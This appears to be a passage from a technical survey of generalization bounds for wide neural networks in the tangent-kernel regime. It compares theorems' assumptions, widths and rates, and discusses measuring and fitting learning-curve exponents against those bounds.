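The radius R can also be computed from the labels. Let Θ be the tangent kernel matrix of the deep network with all its layers trained. By the calculation that produced √Q for two layers, a weight change with R of about √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) fits the labels. The bound then becomes

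L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/N)

up to logarithms, plus the same confidence term. Because only the sign of the output matters, Cao and Gu can replace y with any vector whose entries have the correct signs and a size of at least 1, and use whichever gives the lowest value.

For a two-layer network, Θ is H plus a second kernel matrix from the output weights, so the complexity term is never larger than with H alone. For two inputs at 60 degrees, training both layers reduces this term from 3 to 0.88 when the labels are equal and from 6 to 2.8 when they are opposite. The factor L = 2 in the kernel form offsets part of this reduction, and the resulting bounds are 1.33 and 2.35 respectively, compared with 1.73 and 2.45 for the two-layer theorem.

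Cao and Gu calculated √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/N) for a five-layer network that separates the digit 3 from the digit 8 in MNIST, with varying shares of the labels flipped. The value was small when most labels were correct and rose as more were flipped. It exceeded 1 when half were flipped, which makes the labels random. They concluded that their bounds are informative on real data.

However, the calculation leaves out the factor L, which is 5 here, along with the logarithms and constants. The diagonal entries of Θ are (L + 1)/2 = 3. The argument used for random labels in the two-layer case then shows that flipping a share r of the labels raises the root mean square of L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/N) to at least 5√(4r(1 − r)/3), which reaches 1 when about 3 per cent of the labels are flipped. Like the two-layer experiments, this experiment kept N fixed, so it does not test the 1/√N rate.

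### Width, the smallest eigenvalue and the starting scale

The theorem requires inputs of length 1 and a step size of order R/(m√N), which means each step changes the output on the example it uses by at most about LR/√N. It also requires a width of order N⁷. At N = 1,000, this is 10²¹ neurons in each layer, ignoring factors for the depth and the radius.

The seventh power comes from a cautious estimate of how far the weights move. The proof adds up the lengths of all N steps as if they pointed in the same direction, which gives a distance of R√N/√m per layer. The error of the linear approximation grows as √m times the 4/3 power of this distance, or N^(2/3)·m^(−1/6). Keeping it below 1/√N requires m^(1/6) to be at least N^(7/6), so m must be at least N⁷. Real steps partly cancel, so a network may stay close to its linear approximation at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

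The kernel form also requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ, called λ₀, to be positive, and the required width depends on λ₀. Cao and Gu did not work out this dependence. For two-layer networks, the convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues requires a width of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³), where κ is the scale of the starting weights.

Adding examples never raises λ₀, because the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix is at most that of the kernel matrix of any subset of the examples. With the two-layer kernel H, a single pair of inputs 1 degree apart brings λ₀ down to 0.003 or less, which makes the factor 1/λ₀⁴ at least 10¹⁰. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, call a positive λ₀ a strong assumption, citing Su and Yang's result that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows.

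Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, raised a different objection. The two-layer theorem needs the starting scale κ to shrink as N grows, and they argue that this contradicts the theorem's claim of zero training error. In a wide network the weights hardly move, so the trained output should stay near the starting output, which shrinks to zero with κ and cannot match labels of +1 and −1.

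This argument does not account for the many tiny shifts that add up to a large change in the output of a wide network. The limiting kernel also does not depend on κ, because whether a ReLU neuron is active depends only on the sign of its input. Training therefore still fits the labels when κ is small, provided the width grows in proportion to 1/κ². With κ of order λ₀δ/N, this multiplies the N⁶ above by N², which gives the N⁸ in the two-layer theorem.

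Kim and colleagues also proved a revised bound that keeps κ constant and so avoids this extra width. It replaces the labels y in the complexity term with y − u(0), where u(0) is the vector of the network's initial outputs, because training now also has to cancel those random outputs. If all inputs are orthogonal and κ = 1, this raises the leading term from 2 to about 2.4. Their proof that the revised bound falls as 1/√N assumes that y − u(0) is a sum of the polynomials covered by the two-layer theorem. This is a strange condition on the labels, since u(0) is random.

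### Less width in exchange for a margin

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed λ₀ from the analysis of two-layer networks by assuming a margin. They assume that the weights of an infinitely wide network can be shifted, with no neuron moving more than one unit, to move the linearised output by at least γ towards the correct label on almost every possible input. The margin γ is at most 1/2, because only half the neurons are active on any input.

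Under this assumption the network does not have to fit each label exactly. It only needs the correct sign with some confidence, and scaling up the separating shift by a factor that grows with log N is enough. The fraction of mistakes is then at most

2ε + 16A/(γ²√N) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/2N), with A = √(2 ln(4N/δ)) + ln(4/ε),

for any width of at least 65,536·A²/γ⁸. The number ε is a target for the training loss, which the user can choose.

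All the constants are explicit. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, A is 11.2, the required width is 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons and the bound is 179. The bound falls below 1 at about 450 million examples. The required width grows very slowly with N. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises it by only 15 per cent, whereas a width proportional to N⁷ would grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. But even with the largest possible margin, the required width for 10,000 examples is 2 billion neurons.

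The margin can also depend on N. For random labels it can fall to the order of 1/√N, in which case the bound grows as √N and the required width as N⁴. The bound should grow here, because random labels cannot be predicted. Ji and Telgarsky showed that on a noisy XOR task, where the label depends on whether two of the input's coordinates agree, the margin shrinks no faster than 1/ln N. They also proved that the width must grow as some power of 1/γ in any analysis that starts by separating the data with the initial gradients.

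Their proof relies on a property of two-layer ReLU networks: doubling the trained weights doubles the output. This fails for deeper networks. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the linear approximation can have a constant error throughout training, whereas earlier proofs had required an error close to zero. The required width then grows only as a power of log N if most of the training data have a margin. Without the margin assumption, its theorem needs a width of order N¹², or 10³⁶ neurons at N = 1,000.

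The narrower network pays for this in the bound. Chen and colleagues bound the gap by the smaller of two expressions, plus the usual confidence term:

- 4^L·L²·R·√(m/N)
- L^(3/2)·R/√N + L^(11/3)·R^(4/3)/m^(1/6)

The first expression suits narrow networks, but it grows exponentially with depth. With five layers, R = 1 and a constant of 1, it falls below 1 only when N is more than about 650 million times the width. The second expression has no exponential factor, but its last term does not shrink as N grows, and is as small as 1/√N only if the width is of order N³. The theorem therefore holds for a width that depends only on log N, but at that width the bound is not useful for realistic values of N.

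Li and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on depth and improved the rate to 1/N. Their theorem needs a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithms. For five layers and a margin of 0.1 this is about 10¹⁹ neurons per layer.

### A bound that follows the training path

The 2025 bound by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the 2019 paper) has no minimum width. It applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it requires a loss between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the weights. Its main term is

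Γ = (2/N) · √(drop in training loss) · √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² dt),

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights, and the integral runs over the training time T. A network that fits its data quickly has small gradients for most of the training and therefore a small Γ. On the 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs mentioned above, Γ followed the measured gap between training and test loss as training went on. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave 12,557 for the same network.

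The guarantee also includes a remainder, because a different training set would have led the network along a different path. If T stays fixed as N grows, the remainder falls as N^(−3/4). If T grows in proportion to N, the remainder is of order 1 for a general loss, and the guarantee no longer shrinks.

In the kernel regime, Chen and colleagues derive a simpler form for squared error,

Γ ≤ √( (2λmax/λmin) · (‖f₀ − y‖²/N) · (1 − e^(−2λminT/N)) ),

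where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix during training, and f₀ is now the vector of starting outputs. The formula contains a division by N, but ‖f₀ − y‖² is itself about N for labels of +1 and −1, so the two cancel. Training to a small error in every mode takes a time much longer than N/λmin, which brings the last factor close to 1. What remains is √(2λmax/λmin). This is at least 1.4 at every N, since λmax cannot be smaller than λmin.

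On many datasets the bound grows with N. For example, if all the inputs are at 60 degrees to one another, in a space with enough dimensions for this to be possible, the two-layer kernel H has a smallest eigenvalue of 1/3 and a largest of about N/6. The bound is then 32 at N = 1,000 and 100 at N = 10,000.

The simplification is at fault because the ratio λmax/λmin assumes that the labels always lie along the direction that is slowest to learn. For kernel regression that starts from zero, Chen and colleagues also give the form √(Kmax·Q/N), where Kmax is the largest diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. If all the labels in the 60-degree example are equal, this is 0.017 at N = 10,000. If half are +1 and half are −1, it is 1.2 at every N, because the kernel cannot distinguish the two classes from their inputs.

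### Assumptions, loss, rate and width

The table ignores logarithms and constants. In its rate column, Q is the complexity term for the kernel in question.

| Result | Main assumption | Loss that it bounds | Rate in N | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, two layers | λ₀ > 0, tiny starting weights | Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 | √(Q/N) | N⁸ |
| Kim and colleagues, two layers | λ₀ > 0, constant starting scale | squared error | √(Q/N), with y − u(0) for y | N⁶/λ₀⁴ or more |
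| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, two layers | a small smooth network does well | convex Lipschitz loss | OPT + 1/√N | a power of N |
| Cao and Gu, gradient descent, any depth | margin with random features | 0–1 error | N^(−1/4) | N^(3.5) |
| Cao and Gu, one pass of SGD, any depth | low training loss within radius R | 0–1 error | LR/√N | N⁷ |
| Ji and Telgarsky, two layers | margin γ | 0–1 error | 1/(γ²√N) | 1/γ⁸ |
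| Chen and colleagues, 2019, any depth | margin on most of the data | 0–1 error | 1/√N, with a factor of 4^L | a power of L and 1/γ |
| Li and colleagues, any depth | margin γ | logistic loss | L⁶/(γ²N) | L¹⁶/γ⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, any depth | smooth Lipschitz loss | the training loss, between 0 and 1 | depends on the training path | any |

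## Measuring the learning curve of a wide network

Most of the theorems above cover networks far wider than anyone can train. To compare such a bound with a measured learning curve, an experimenter therefore has to choose between measuring the kernel predictor, which represents the infinitely wide network, and measuring a finite network. Their curves can have different exponents on the same data.

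### The kernel predictor or a finite network

The kernel predictor k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y is closest to what the theorems assume. It has no width, learning rate or random starting weights. *Neural Tangents* (2019) describes a Python library that computes it for a given architecture. In the paper's example, the exact result closely matched an ensemble of 100 trained networks with layers 2,048 neurons wide.

The main obstacle is the computation and storage required. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 takes less than one GPU minute for a simple Gaussian kernel, but about 300 GPU hours for the kernel of a ten-layer convolutional network. The paper's largest matrix, for five million images, filled about 100 terabytes.

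Numerical shortcuts can distort the learning curve. Lee (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that rounding errors limit kernel performance beyond a critical dataset size. Adlam and colleagues tested approximations that replace the kernel matrix with one of rank up to 50,000. On 1.6 million images, these had a much higher error than the full matrix. A rank limit of 50,000 has no effect while N is smaller than that, so the added error would appear on a learning curve as a plateau at large N.

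A finite network takes less compute, but it may not be in the kernel regime. Lee found that large learning rates and weight decay both break the correspondence between network and kernel. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that a wide network's test error approaches its kernel's when the learning rate is small enough. One check is to lower the learning rate until the test error stops changing, and compare that error with the kernel's at the same N.

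### Subsets, repeats and the test set

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* describes a simple procedure: shuffling the data, training on subsets that double in size over two or three orders of magnitude, and scoring every model on one held-out set that overlaps with none of the subsets.

Nested subsets, where each contains all the smaller ones, suit kernels because the matrix for the largest subset already contains the others. However, half of each subset's examples also appear in the next smaller one, so one unlucky draw shifts several points in the same direction and the curve looks smoother than it should. Repeating the whole sequence with new shuffles shows the real scatter. Independent subsets avoid the problem but use more data. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) train several models on separate parts of the data, such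 as four models on four quarters. A finite network must also be trained from several random initialisations at each N.

The held-out set has to be large. With 10,000 test images, a true error of 4 per cent has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the true error. If two neighbouring points have independent errors of this relative size, the slope over one doubling of N is uncertain by about 0.1. Over a 128-fold range of N, the uncertainty is about 0.015.

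### One stopping rule for every N

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, which adds ρ times the squared norm of the function to the average training loss. After training time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a mode with eigenvalue λ. With a ridge penalty, the fraction is λ/(λ + ρ). If ρ = 1/t, both fractions are close to 1 when λ is much larger than 1/t, and close to λt when it is much smaller. If the stopping time changes with N, the effective ridge therefore changes too.

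Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, worked out what such a ridge does to the slope. They assume that the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), and use a number r for how well the target lines up with the leading modes. When r is below 1 and the labels have no noise, the squared error falls with exponent 2αr without a ridge, and 2ℓr with a ridge of N^(−ℓ) if ℓ is smaller than α. For odd against even digits in MNIST and a polynomial kernel, they measured α = 1.2 and r = 0.15. Four stopping rules would then produce four exponents:

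| Stopping rule, at a fixed learning rate and batch size | Equivalent ridge | Exponent for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Train until every mode has converged | none | 0.36 |
| Same number of passes over the data | 1/N | 0.30 |
| Steps in proportion to √N | 1/√N | 0.15 |
| Same number of steps | constant | 0 |

Label noise also changes the slope. When Cui and colleagues added random noise to the MNIST labels and used no ridge, the squared error levelled off above the noise variance because the kernel kept fitting the noise. With the best ridge at each N, their theory predicts an exponent of 2αr/(1 + 2αr), or 0.26, when N is large.

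The stopping rule should also match the theorem. The two-layer bound √(2Q/N) applies to a network trained until it fits the labels, so the measured curve should come from networks trained the same way. A curve measured at the best stopping time gives the error of a different predictor, and if the experimenter picks that time using the test set, the curve is also slightly too low.

### The loss on the vertical axis

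If a squared error falls towards 0 as a power law, its square root falls with half the exponent. Mean absolute error behaves like the square root as long as the errors shrink without changing the shape of their distribution. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) therefore uses half the exponent on a dataset scored by mean absolute error. The guarantee √(2Q/N) limits a Lipschitz loss such as capped absolute error, so a squared-error exponent of 0.4 should be halved to 0.2 before the comparison.

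An error floor removes the factor of two between the exponents of the squared error and its root. If the squared error is c + aN^(−β) and c is much larger than the second term, its root is approximately √c + (a/(2√c))·N^(−β), so both curves approach their floors with the same exponent.

No fixed factor converts between other losses. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, image classifiers trained on ImageNet had an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error (the first guess is wrong), 0.488 for top-5 error (the first five guesses are all wrong) and 0.35 for cross-entropy, the training loss.

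### Fitting the slope

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, reported error measurements that show how uncertain a slope can be. They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses, then repeated the experiment with each network's initial output subtracted. Each slope below is calculated from their measurements over one doubling of N.

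| N | Error, usual networks | Slope | Error, starting output subtracted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.0% | | 15.0% | |
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 0.35 | 12.0% | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 9.7% | 0.29 | 9.7% | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 8.1% | 0.26 | 8.3% | 0.22 |
| 8,000 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 6.7% | 0.31 |
| 16,000 | 5.5% | 0.27 | 5.5% | 0.29 |
| 32,000 | 5.0% | 0.14 | 4.6% | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 4.1% | 0.27 | 4.2% | 0.14 |

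The usual networks seem to plateau at 32,000 examples and then recover, while the others seem to plateau at 64,000. Both plateaus are probably noise, and a fit to only the last two points would give 0.27 or 0.14.

The assumed error floor affects the fitted exponent just as much. On a log–log plot, a straight line through all eight points for the usual networks has a slope of 0.26 and passes within 6 per cent of each error. Subtracting an assumed floor of 2 per cent raises the slope to 0.37 and brings the fit within 4 per cent. Vyas and colleagues fitted A(1/N + α)^β, which levels off once 1/N is smaller than α, and reported an exponent of 0.307. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and range of N used to fit it.

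Hoiem and colleagues fitted α + ηN^γ and found that the three parameters were individually unstable. The predicted floor, α, varied widely when they refitted the curve to resampled points, but the error at a given N and the local slope there were much more stable. They also weight each point by its reliability, using a variance with one part for random starts and another that shrinks as 1/N. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits each repeat separately and reports the spread of the exponents, which shows the uncertainty directly.

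The fit should leave out training-set sizes where the power law does not hold. On ImageNet, networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did no better than guessing. For kernels, Adlam and colleagues saw a flatter slope between 10 and 100 examples, followed by a steadier power law over four to five orders of magnitude. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) drops the small-data points by eye and gives the larger subsets more weight. It is better to choose the cut-off before looking at the slope.

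Real plateaus can also occur in the middle of a curve. For example, suppose a target on the 50-dimensional sphere from the first section has 90 per cent of its variance in linear modes and 10 per cent in quadratic ones. By the approximate formula in that section, the squared error is about 0.094 at N = 100, 0.056 at 1,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. The exponent is only 0.22 over the first factor of ten, because at N = 100 the network has already learned the linear part and has barely started on the quadratic part. Over the second factor of ten it is 1.0.

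*LCDB 1.1* (2025) is a database of learning curves that flags curves that are not convex or whose error rises with more training data. For a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, 11 per cent of 72 datasets produced such a curve with raw inputs and 4 per cent with standardised inputs.

### Measured exponents

*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) reports learning curves for Gaussian and Laplace kernels, not tangent kernels, on two-class versions of MNIST (odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes). The curves were averaged over 400 runs and fitted over the last tenfold increase in N. The squared error fell as about N^−0.4 on MNIST and N^−0.1 on CIFAR-10. The exponents were about the same for kernels of different widths, and for the fraction of mistakes made by a support vector machine. At these rates, halving the squared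 error takes about six times as much data on MNIST and about 1,000 times as much on CIFAR-10.

Spigler and colleagues noted that both values are below 1/2, the exponent that earlier theory guarantees if the target has a finite RKHS norm. They also estimated the exponents by measuring how much of the labels lies beyond the first N modes, which doesn't require training on subsets, and got 0.36 and 0.07.

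*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* measures learning curves for practical networks, using about 50 years of GPU time. The researchers chose a new network size for each N, which changes the curve. For translation, the curves for networks of a fixed size fell towards a floor with exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, while the curve for the best network at each N fell with an exponent of about 0.13 and had no visible floor. A theorem about a fixed architecture corresponds to the fixed-size curves.

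| Measurement | Learner | Error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* | best recurrent network at each N, translation | wrong words or word pieces | 0.13 |
| same | best recurrent network at each N, word prediction | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| same | best image network at each N, ImageNet | wrong first guess | 0.31 |
| same | speech recognition networks | wrong characters | 0.30 |
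| Spigler and colleagues | Gaussian and Laplace kernels, MNIST | squared error | 0.4 |
| same | Gaussian and Laplace kernels, CIFAR-10 | squared error | 0.1 |
| Vyas and colleagues | convolutional network, dogs and horses | wrong class | 0.307 |
| same | its infinite-width tangent kernel | wrong class | 0.213 |

Viering and Loog object that the deep-learning results come without measures of fit or competing formulas, so a power law is only a good candidate. Later measurements partly address this, but they give conflicting evidence on what sets the exponent. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted 71 curves from nine methods on eight datasets, with ten random seeds per point. Using one exponent per dataset for all methods hardly worsened the fit on seven of the eight datasets. On three datasets, the curves fell towards fitted floors with exponents of about 0.16 to 0.18. On a fourth,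 the exponent was 0.0055, which makes the curve almost a straight line in ln N. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) found power laws up to about 28,000 examples, but the exponents of its fully connected networks tended to rise with network size.

### When the network and its kernel differ

Vyas and colleagues asked whether a network's learning-curve exponent matches that of its own tangent kernel. One task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic photographs, and the other was to tell odd from even house numbers in SVHN. Each task had over 600,000 images. They trained every model with squared error, labels of +1 and −1, and the same optimiser. They compared the network with its infinite-width kernel and its empirical kernel, which uses the gradients of the finite network at its random initialisation.

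On the animal photographs, the exponents for the fraction of mistakes were 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite kernel and 0.185 for the empirical kernel. On the house numbers, they were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19 in the same order. If the error had no floor, halving it on the photographs would take about 10 times as much data for the network and about 26 times as much for the infinite kernel.

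The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's under most changes to the set-up. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer, instead of 64, had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Training to convergence gave 0.292 for a wider network and 0.219 for the infinite kernel. But a learning rate 1,000 times smaller lowered the network's exponent to 0.204, about the same as the kernel's. The network's advantage therefore depends at least partly on a large learning rate, which the kernel theorems exclude. As width increased at a fixed N of 4,000, the network's error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's.

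The network outperforms its initial kernel by changing the kernel during training, and the kernel has to keep improving as N grows. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel from a network trained on N examples and found that, when fitted to the same examples, this kernel matched the network's error. But a kernel extracted after training on 16,000 or 64,000 examples and then held fixed had a learning-curve exponent of only about 0.10 on the photographs.

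This does not happen on every task. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) found that, for fully connected networks on images, the fixed kernel had the lower error. The paper also derives exponents for two-layer networks learning a random function on a sphere. For very smooth targets in five dimensions, the squared-error exponent is 2.5 for the tangent kernel and 1.75 for a network that learns features. For rough targets the two exponents are equal. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) presents a model in which feature learning raises the exponent only on hard tasks, whose targets depend heavily on modes with small eigenvalues.

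A bound that covers only the kernel might still lie above the error of a network outside the kernel regime, but no theorem guarantees it. Even a perfect kernel bound would have the wrong slope for the photographs, because it could never fall below the kernel's learning curve. With the exponents for training to convergence, 0.219 for the kernel and 0.292 for the network, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows by about 18 per cent for every tenfold increase in N.

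If the kernel's error keeps falling as N^(−0.219), a valid bound of the form √(2Q/N) cannot fall faster, so Q must grow at least as fast as N^0.56.

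## Bound and curve side by side on a known target

Cohen and colleagues used targets with known coefficients on a sphere, where the kernel modes are known polynomials. This makes it possible to calculate both the bound and the learning curve for the same task. For the labels of a photograph dataset, the exact RKHS norm is unknown because nobody can write those labels as a sum of kernel modes.

### The experiment

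The inputs lie on the 50-dimensional sphere described in the first section, and the kernel is that of the same four-layer network. The first target is a random mixture of the 50 linear modes and the 1,274 quadratic modes. The two groups contribute equally to the target's mean square, which is 1, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1. The labels contain no noise.

For each N up to 3,500, Cohen and colleagues solved the kernel regression exactly and computed its squared error on new inputs by numerical integration. They repeated this with new training sets, typically ten, until the standard error was below 5 per cent of the mean. They smoothed each curve over neighbouring values of N, within about √N, because their theory averages over N in the same way. For comparison, they plotted ordinary least squares, which can learn only the linear half of the target, so its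 error stays above 0.5 however large N is.

These are curves of exact kernel regression, and Cohen and colleagues trained no networks to produce them.

A separate experiment in the same paper did train networks, with one hidden layer of 16,384 neurons, on 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions. With the usual scale of starting weights, the network's test error was 0.307 and the kernel's was 0.317. With weight scales chosen to minimise the predicted error, the network's test error fell to 0.078 and the kernel's to 0.141. The kernel figures are averages over many training sets, but the networks were all trained on the same one, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

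### Where the share formula comes from

The first section gave the share of a mode that the kernel learns from N examples as λ/(λ + σ²/N). Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive it from kernel regression with label noise of variance σ², which chooses the function f that minimises

‖f‖² + (1/σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

Here ‖f‖² is the squared RKHS norm. Now replace the sum over the N training examples by N times its average over the whole input distribution. Because the modes are orthogonal, the problem splits into a separate one for each mode k. If the target has coefficient gₖ, the regression picks the fₖ that minimises

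fₖ²/λₖ + (N/σ²)(gₖ − fₖ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

fₖ = gₖ · λₖ/(λₖ + σ²/N).

The first term penalises modes with small eigenvalues more heavily, and the second penalises errors more heavily as N grows. As a result, mode k, with eigenvalue λₖ, stays almost unlearned until N is comparable to σ²/λₖ.

Replacing the sum with an average is reasonable only for large N. Sollich and Williams (2004) call this a continuum limit in *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*. The approximation fails completely when σ² is 0, because the formula then implies that the kernel learns every mode perfectly from a single example. That is the case that matters here, since a network trained to convergence in the kernel regime corresponds to regression without noise.

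Cohen and colleagues got round this by finding a source of noise inside the kernel. They cut off the kernel's power series in the dot product x·x′ after the cubic term. In 50 dimensions, the dot product of two random inputs is typically about 0.14 in size, and its fourth power is about 0.0004, so the discarded terms almost vanish for pairs of different inputs. For an input paired with itself, the dot product and all its powers are 1, so the discarded terms add up to 0.018. Label noise of variance 0.018 would add exactly the same amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. This effective noise represents the fine detail that the kernel can't learn from a few thousand examples.

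### The curve in numbers

As in the first section, the eigenvalues are λ₁ = 7.27 × 10⁻³ for the linear modes and λ₂ = 5.98 × 10⁻⁶ for the quadratic ones. At N = 1,000, σ²/N is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The error left in the linear half is negligible, and the squared error is

½ × (1.8/(0.598 + 1.8))² ≈ 0.28.

At N = 3,500 the same calculation gives 0.107. The exponent between the two points is 0.77, but the curve is not a power law. The formula's exponent at any N is twice the share of the quadratic half learned so far, so it is 0.5 at N = 1,000 and 1.1 at N = 3,500. It tends to 2 as that share approaches 1, but the measurements stop long before then.

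The paper misprints σ²/N at N = 1,000 as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, ten times too large, and reverses the inequality with λ₁. At the printed value, only 3 per cent of the quadratic half would be learned. The correct value, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, is three times λ₂, which fits the paper's remark that the quadratic modes are suppressed by a factor of about 3.

The leading formula also underestimates the error. Cohen and colleagues derived a next-order correction, which always raises the error, and reported excellent agreement between their predictions and the measured curve. They estimated the correction's relative size at about 51/N, or 0.05 at N = 1,000, counting only the constant mode and the 50 linear modes. The 1,274 quadratic and 22,050 cubic modes each contribute very little, but together they bring the figure to 0.57. Until these modes are learned, they act as additional noise. With the correction, the squared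 error is about 0.37 at N = 1,000 and 0.16 at N = 3,500, and the exponent between those two points is 0.67.

### The bound for the same target

For a general kernel and functions with an RKHS norm of at most B, the main term of the two-layer bound becomes

2B·√(K(x,x)/N).

Cohen and colleagues did not evaluate any bound for their target, but their numbers are enough to do so. The squared norm is

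0.5/λ₁ + 0.5/λ₂ ≈ 69 + 83,600 ≈ 83,700,

so B is about 289. K(x,x) is the sum of all the eigenvalues, each counted once per mode, plus the discarded 0.018. This comes to 3.58, and the bound is about 1,095/√N.

The table compares the bound with the root-mean-square error, which is always at least as large as the mean absolute error that the bound limits.

| N | Squared error, leading formula | Its root | Squared error, with correction | Its root | Bound |
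|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 24 |
| 3,500 | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 19 |

The bound is vacuous throughout this comparison, since it falls below 1 only past 1.2 million examples. The confidence term is 0.13 at N = 1,000 and hardly affects the bound. The target is a quadratic polynomial on the sphere with at most 1,325 coefficients, so a least-squares fit of all quadratic polynomials would recover it exactly from 1,325 noiseless examples.

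Over this range the root of the squared error falls more slowly than 1/√N. Its decay exponent between N = 1,000 and N = 3,500 is 0.39 by the leading formula and 0.34 with the correction, so the ratio of the bound to the corrected root shrinks from 57 to 47. The root starts to fall faster than 1/√N, and the ratio starts to grow, at about N = 3,000 by the leading formula or 3,400 with the correction, once the kernel has learned roughly half of the quadratic part.

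The bound is smaller if we replace the squared norm of the target with Q, the sum of gₖ²/(λₖ + σ²/N) over the modes. The minimisation above also gives an estimate of Q, which is about 21,000 at N = 1,000 and 45,000 at N = 3,500, and keeps growing towards 83,700. The bound is then 17 at N = 1,000 and 14 at N = 3,500. This is tighter than 1,095/√N but falls much more slowly with N, with an exponent of only 0.19.

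### Why the two numbers are so far apart

The quadratic half contributes almost all of the squared norm, so the bound is close to √(2K(x,x)/(λ₂N)). It drops below 1 when N passes 2K(x,x)/λ₂, or 1.2 million. According to the leading formula, the kernel has learned half of the quadratic part when N reaches σ²/λ₂, or about 3,000. The bound's threshold is 400 times larger, mainly because it contains K(x,x) = 3.58 where the formula's contains σ² = 0.018.

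The constant and linear modes account for 3.55 of the 3.58. The regression has learned these modes after about 100 examples, and from then on the error comes almost entirely from the other modes. The bound still includes the constant and linear modes at every N, because it covers every function whose norm is small enough, including those that don't fit the training labels.

*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the RKHS norm of a function stays the same when the input distribution changes, as long as the support does not. The eigenvalues and the coefficients change together, and the changes cancel in the norm. K(x,x) is 3.58 everywhere on the sphere, so the figure of 1,095/√N holds for any distribution of inputs there.

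The learning curve depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they were concentrated very close to a five-dimensional subspace, the target would have only 20 coefficients on that subspace, and a kernel could learn most of it from far fewer examples. The bound would still be 35 at N = 1,000.

### A target with an infinite norm

Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target |w·x|, where w is a random vector of length √50. This function is not a polynomial and has modes of every even degree. About 64 per cent of its mean square comes from the constant mode, just under a third from the quadratic modes, and about 4 per cent from higher degrees. The predictions again agreed well with the measured curve. The corrected theory, with the higher degrees treated as unlearned, gives a predicted squared error of about 0.14 at N = 3,500, compared with 0.36 for always predicting the mean.

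No bound of the form "constant divided by √N" exists for this target, because its RKHS norm is infinite. For a two-layer network without biases, Cohen and colleagues give the eigenvalues in closed form. From these, the modes of even degree l together add to the squared norm an amount proportional to

D/(50(l + 1) + (l − 1)²),

where D is the number of modes of degree l. D grows roughly as l⁴⁸, so the sum diverges. Deeper ReLU kernels have eigenvalues that shrink at the same rate, so depth does not help.

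The 4 per cent of the target in high degrees causes this, though it barely affects the error at these sample sizes. A network with two hidden neurons could represent |w·x| exactly, as the sum of a ReLU of w·x and a ReLU of −w·x, but the kernel must approximate the same kink with smooth polynomials. Q is finite for any given training set, so the label-dependent bound can still be computed, but Q grows without limit as N increases.

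### Squared error against a line for another loss

Cohen and colleagues plot the curves beside a 1/√N line on log–log axes and conclude that no such line can fit them nearly as precisely as their own predictions do. The curves show squared error, but the three theorems the paper cites cover other losses. The theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues applies to losses such as absolute error, and the two by Cao and Gu bound the fraction of mistakes, which has no meaning for a real-valued target.

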